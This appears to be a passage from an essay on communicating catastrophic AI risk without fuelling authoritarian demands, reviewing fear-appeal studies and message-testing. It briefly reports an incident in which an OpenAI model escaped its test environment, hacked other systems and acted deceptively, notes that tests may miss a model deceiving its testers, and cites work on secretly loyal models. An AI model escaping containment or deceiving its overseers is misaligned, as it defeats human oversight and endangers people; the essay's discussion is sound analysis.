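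The reply is that AI could make authoritarian rule easier whether or not anyone warns about it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. A general who wants to seize power needs soldiers, and a president who wants to ignore an election needs officials to carry out the orders, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues also warned that a company or government could secretly train widely used models to be loyal to it, or keep the most capable models for itself.

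Less advanced AI already helps governments monitor and punish people. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in China. They found some of the same problems in both democracies and autocracies, such as police access to centralised government records and regulation too patchy to deter misuse. Systems run by security and military institutions often escaped formal oversight.

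Sania and colleagues chose the systems partly because they were used for surveillance, predictive policing or control of information, so the comparison can't show how often AI has these effects. But it is evidence against the idea that leaving AI ungoverned keeps it from the state, because governments can buy and use the technology even when they don't regulate it.

Amodei makes the related argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that if careful developers refuse to build advanced AI, authoritarian powers may end up with it. This is an argument for continuing to build AI, which Amodei's company profits from doing. The argument doesn't by itself show that warning the public makes repression less likely.

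Silence would carry the greater authoritarian risk only if warnings led to rules that restrain governments and companies, and they may not. Safety laws often exclude the military, as the European Union's AI Act does. A public worried only about AI escaping human control might also support putting all advanced AI development in one secret government laboratory. That could make an escape less likely, but it would give whoever controlled the laboratory the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear.

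The two sides disagree less about some policies than about the warnings. Published safety plans, whistleblower protections and independent audits could expose both a dangerous model and an official misusing one. They give outsiders more information without giving one institution control over AI. Howard's objection applies much more strongly to exclusive licences, and Davidson and colleagues would have their own reasons to worry if only one licensee remained.

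Staying silent also leaves decisions to people who already know about the technology, including company executives and defence officials. The June memo on military AI got far less public attention than that autumn's warnings, yet it gave the government a concrete power over AI companies. Less public worry would not have prevented the memo, but people who knew more about the technology might have asked who would be allowed to switch the system off.

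## How to convey catastrophic risk without encouraging authoritarian demands

People who believe that AI could kill everyone can choose which remedies to mention, whom to hold responsible and who should deliver the warning, but they shouldn't understate the danger to protect the audience's political attitudes. A doctor who calls a dangerous tumour harmless may keep the patient calm, but the patient then can't make an informed decision about treatment. Voters who hear a softened warning about AI are in a similar position. Exaggeration is wrong for the same reason, and a speaker who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% should say so.

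Playing down a danger can also fail to reassure people. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes how European governments reacted to the Chernobyl nuclear accident by telling people that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident. Another 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened, and 43% wanted to know about prevention and the effects of radiation. People who do believe that a danger is small tend to ignore it. In 1988 American health and environmental officials urged people in about 80 million homes to test for radon, a gas that causes lung cancer. Testing was cheap and easy, but few people responded, mainly because they underestimated the danger.

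A blunt warning about AI doesn't necessarily drive an audience away. After the Harvard talk on extinction, Kestin and Soares found that respondents' median estimate of the risk had risen from 50% to 70%, and 96% agreed that it should be a global priority. But the audience had chosen to attend, so they were unlikely to stop listening.

### The extended parallel process model

Witte's extended parallel process model, first published in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), is an influential theory of how people respond to frightening messages. It holds that people first judge how severe a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If they consider it serious, they then judge whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy). For example, people worried about skin cancer may believe that sunscreen prevents it but doubt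 that they will remember to wear it.

People who feel able to deal with the danger try to reduce it, which Witte calls danger control. Those who don't feel able try to reduce their fear instead, which is fear control.

| Perceived threat | Perceived efficacy | Predicted response | How someone might react to a warning about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High or low | None | Forgets about it |
| High | High | Danger control | Asks a candidate about safety testing |
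| High | Low | Fear control | Avoids news about AI, or decides that the experts are lying |

People switch from danger control to fear control at a "critical point", when the threat begins to seem greater than their ability to deal with it. Someone with moderate confidence may therefore become more willing to act as a threat grows, then suddenly give up. This makes extinction a difficult subject, because the threat could hardly be greater and one person can do very little about it.

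The model predicts denial and avoidance, not authoritarian preferences. Someone who has decided that AI is harmless has no reason to want a dictator to control it. To predict that low efficacy makes people favour authoritarian rule, we need another theory, such as compensatory control theory, which says that people who feel powerless look to a strong government. The model also fits politics awkwardly, because Witte counts angry protests against a nearby nuclear reactor as fear control, even though protesters sometimes get reactors closed.

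### What frightening messages achieve

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger to persuade people to do something about it. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 participants. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction, enough to move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about its 61st percentile.

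Messages that included an efficacy statement had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those that didn't. This supports part of Witte's model. But the model also implies that many messages without an efficacy statement should have failed or backfired, and those messages still worked. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear appeals reliably backfired. Very frightening messages worked about as well as moderately frightening ones, although only 21 samples allowed that comparison.

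Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, analysed much of the same research but separated the two kinds of efficacy. The average effect was 0.35 when a message included a statement that the remedy works and 0.18 when it didn't. Reassuring people about their own ability made no reliable difference (0.29 with reassurance and 0.31 without). If this applies to AI, offering a convincing remedy matters more than making each reader feel capable. However, the comparison is mostly between separate experiments, which also differed in other ways.

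All these figures measure whether people moved towards what the message recommended. A frightening message that recommended martial law would count as effective if it increased support for martial law. Anyone who warns about AI should therefore think carefully about what they recommend.

### Why health advice may not carry over to politics

Most of this research is about health, which accounts for 202 of the 248 samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis. A smoker who quits gets much of the benefit without needing anyone else to agree, whereas one voter who supports AI regulation has almost no effect unless millions of others do too. Fear appeals also worked about twice as well for one-off actions, such as getting vaccinated, as for repeated ones. Health messages often recommend one-off actions, while political campaigns usually need people to keep taking part.

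Results on collective problems are less encouraging. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of only 0.06 for environmental topics. In *Effects of fear on donations to climate change mitigation* (2023), Palosaari, Herne and colleagues showed 1,517 Americans either threatening or neutral material about climate change, with or without information about an effective climate organisation. The material changed how afraid and how capable people felt, but the threat didn't detectably increase donations, even when people also received the information about the organisation. The journal had accepted the study's design before the results were known, so the results couldn't affect whether it was published.

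Palosaari and colleagues also point out that people may resist a warning that conflicts with their political identity, although they found no difference in this resistance between Republicans and others. AI is less partisan than climate change in America, but that may change.

### Pair the danger with a remedy that works

A warning should name a remedy that could plausibly reduce the danger it describes. Independent testing or a halt to development might reduce the risk of extinction, but strong passwords, though useful, would not.

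In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious had groups of conservatives and liberals rate messages about AI as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Roniger's hopeful article, which described promising safety work, increased support for an AI regulator at least as much as the frightening one did.

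There is good evidence that health warnings are more persuasive when they include a remedy. The evidence for AI warnings is weaker, and it is not known whether including a remedy also makes authoritarian demands less likely.

### Show that the country or the public can act

People may agree that safety tests would work but doubt that their government will require them. The British climate experiments tentatively linked this kind of doubt to hostility, and the American experiments on social breakdown linked powerlessness to support for authoritarian rule.

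Granulo's experiments linked messages about job losses to distrust of democracy. LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026) reports that Granulo suggests telling people that AI's future "is not predetermined, but can be shaped through democratic choices". Nobody has yet shown that saying this restores trust. A speaker can make the point truthfully by mentioning that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, without implying that those laws are enough.

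Crediting voters and legislatures is safer than crediting a particular leader. A message such as "The president can save us" also expresses confidence in the country, but it encourages people to give the president more power.

### Name remedies that keep courts, elections and oversight

The pandemic experiments suggest that frightened people are less likely to accept an illiberal measure if they can choose a milder one. A warning can offer a milder option by describing a measure together with a check on it. For example, it could describe a regulator that can halt a project and a court that can overrule the regulator.

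Engagious tested six policies: federal safety tests, compulsory incident reports, a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, stronger export controls on chips, state laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres. In the first round, participants supported them whether or not they worried about catastrophe. None of the policies requires a government to weaken elections or courts, though a law on kill switches would need to specify who can order a shutdown and who reviews the order. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Mentioning oversight may therefore win support as well as protect liberty.

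This recommendation has a fairly strong basis in the pandemic experiments, but they compared policies, not warnings with and without safeguards.

### Avoid blaming a nation or group

A warning that blames "the Chinese" for the danger could increase hostility toward Chinese people generally, much as terrorist attacks can turn people against groups they associate with the attackers. Naming the government or company that did something, and saying what it did, is more accurate and still lets people hold a reckless company responsible.

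A truthful warning sometimes has to mention international rivalry, because rules in one country may not stop developers in another. Some of the conservative men in Engagious' groups worried that American regulation would leave China free to continue. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, so a speaker can address this worry by proposing one. The evidence for this recommendation is indirect because it comes from studies of terrorism.

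### Have trusted figures reject illiberal measures

A politician who warns about AI could also say that no AI emergency would justify postponing an election. This might matter most to supporters of the politician's own party. In the pandemic experiments, a party's backing mostly strengthened its supporters' preference for liberal options, but the effects were small. This recommendation is therefore the least certain of those given here.

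A retired judge or a conservative governor might do more than a famous AI executive to persuade conservatives that safety rules and constitutional limits belong together. In Engagious' first round, warnings attributed to Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives.

Explicitly rejecting authoritarian government when nobody has proposed it could draw attention to the idea. A speaker might therefore wait until emergency powers are under discussion to reject it, and until then recommend measures that include checks on power.

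### Replacing catastrophe with more concrete harms

Some campaigners think it is better to talk about everyday concerns than about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers they have never experienced. They recommend starting with jobs, children and relationships, then using the resulting public pressure to win laws that also reduce catastrophic risks.

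An October 2025 study tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions by picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

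This is good evidence that those three messages about existential risk were less compelling than the ones about jobs. It doesn't show that they failed to persuade people, because some message always ranks last, even if they all work. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone later signed a petition or contacted a politician. The psychological explanation is doubtful too, because Trippenbach and colleagues rely partly on terror management theory, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no support for that theory's predictions about fear appeals that mention death.

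Events may also have made catastrophe easier to imagine. Between Engagious' two rounds, details emerged of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Participants found catastrophic risks much more plausible when Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the incident. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, and focus groups are small, so the incident may not explain all of the increase.

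Speakers can therefore make catastrophe concrete without changing the subject. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one of several stories about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, and stories with identifiable victims increased it more than stories with statistics. The researchers say this is because stories about individuals were more vivid.

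Talking about jobs instead may do political harm, given the loss of trust in democracy that Granulo and colleagues found. No one has directly compared the effects of job-loss and extinction warnings on this trust, so it is too early to assume that talking about jobs is safer for democracy. Messages about children carry a different risk, because parents alarmed by what chatbots tell their children may want someone to monitor conversations, which would reduce everyone's privacy.

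The substitution can also produce the wrong laws. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety testing, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which might help against catastrophe. They acknowledge that campaigns might instead lead to age limits or parental controls. Campaigners who fear extinction but speak only about jobs are also hiding their main reason for wanting a law. If they worry about both, they can discuss both. Engagious found that a message moving from present problems to catastrophe and then to remedies appealed to both conservatives and liberals.

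### One warning written two ways

The following invented warning contains several of the features that might encourage authoritarian demands:

> AI could kill everyone on Earth. Greedy tech elites have lost control of it, and the Chinese are racing to build it first. Congress is useless. We have no more time for debate, and someone has to take charge before it's too late.

A revised version keeps the danger but changes nearly everything else:

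> AI could kill everyone. Nobody knows how to guarantee that people could control a system far more capable than they are. In 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked others. Congress can require independent safety tests and let a regulator halt dangerous projects, with a right of appeal to the courts. Tests may miss some dangers, so the regulator should also be able to pause development until we have better tests. China's government wants advanced AI too, so we need an agreement that binds both China and the United States. You can ask your representative to support these measures.

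| Original | Revision | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "AI could kill everyone on Earth" | None | A softer sentence would understate the risk |
| "Greedy tech elites have lost control" | A specific incident and an unsolved problem | Readers can check the evidence, and the message doesn't blame a whole class of people |
| "The Chinese are racing" | China's government, followed by a proposed agreement | The message keeps the relevant fact and offers a response to it |
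| "Congress is useless" | What Congress can do | Readers learn that an elected body could act |
| "Someone has to take charge" | Tests, a regulator and appeals | The remedy is specific and includes a check on power |
| No mention of limits | "Tests may miss some dangers" | The message doesn't promise more safety than tests can provide |

A speaker who thinks Congress has performed badly can still say so. "Congress has done too little, and voters can change that" criticises Congress without suggesting that the country needs a different system of government. If a politician proposes dealing with AI by decree, a well-known member of the same party could say that AI is no reason to bypass Congress or the courts.

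The revised version is more than twice as long, which is a disadvantage on a placard or in a television interview. If there is room for only two sentences, the most important things to include are probably the danger and a remedy with a check on it: "AI could kill everyone. Congress should let a regulator stop dangerous projects, under court supervision."

### Objections

In Roniger's experiment, people who felt more hopeful tended to support a pause less, which may worry those campaigning for one. But hope that AI will turn out well is different from hope that a pause will work. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that positive messages about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation among 2,142 Americans. Those messages praised the technology, so they gave people less reason to restrict it. Saying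 that a pause could give researchers time to solve the problem offers people both hope and a reason to support the pause. Researchers haven't tested whether this message avoids the loss of support. A speaker who thinks a pause is necessary should still say so, even if a milder proposal would be more popular.

Claims about efficacy may also be false. Nobody knows whether safety tests would catch a model that was trying to deceive its testers, and telling people that tests will keep them safe could leave them less protected. Speakers can avoid this by saying what a measure would do and where it might fail. Admitting these limits may not make a message much less persuasive. In Bigsby and Albarracín's meta-analysis, messages that cast doubt on their own remedy had an average effect of 0.23, no worse than the 0.18 for messages that didn't mention whether it worked, though the first figure is based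 on only 17 comparisons. Someone who believes that no remedy would work can't follow this advice in full, but can still avoid blaming a nationality and oppose illiberal measures.

The most serious objection to choosing words for their political effect is that it can be manipulative, particularly if the speaker hides relevant facts or invents reassuring ones. But every warning has to include some facts and leave out others, and the original version above is no more neutral than the revision. A reasonable test is whether the speaker would be willing to explain each choice to the audience. A speaker could easily say, "I mentioned the courts because I don't want this danger to become an excuse for unchecked power," but wouldn't want to admit, "I talked about your job because you wouldn't have cared about my real concern."

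Communicators have a practical reason to pass the test too. In Witte's model, people who feel manipulated may reject a warning to control their fear. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes research from 1953 in which frightening messages provoked defensive reactions, including aggression toward the communicator. Scientists may also want to separate their evidence about the danger from their preferred policies, so that people who dislike the policies don't dismiss the evidence.

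### Which recommendations researchers have tested

No published experiment appears to have applied any of these recommendations to a warning about AI catastrophe and then measured authoritarian preferences. The table lists the closest tests.

| Recommendation | Closest test | Did it measure authoritarian preferences? |
|---|---|---|
| Pair the danger with a remedy | Fear appeals, mostly about health | No |
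| Show that the country or public can act | British climate warnings and American experiments on powerlessness | Only the American ones, which made people feel less powerful, not more |
| Name remedies that keep checks on power | Choices between pandemic policies | Yes, but the researchers didn't vary the warning |
| Avoid blaming a nation or group | Comparisons between studies of terrorism | The main evidence is about hostility toward groups |
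| Have trusted figures reject illiberal measures | Party and expert endorsements in the pandemic | Yes, but the figures proposed measures instead of rejecting them |

A campaign could begin to fill this gap by testing its own messages before using them. By the formula given earlier, showing each version of the warning above to about 1,570 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in support for illiberal measures. Because the two versions differ in several ways, the test would show which was safer but not which change made it safer.
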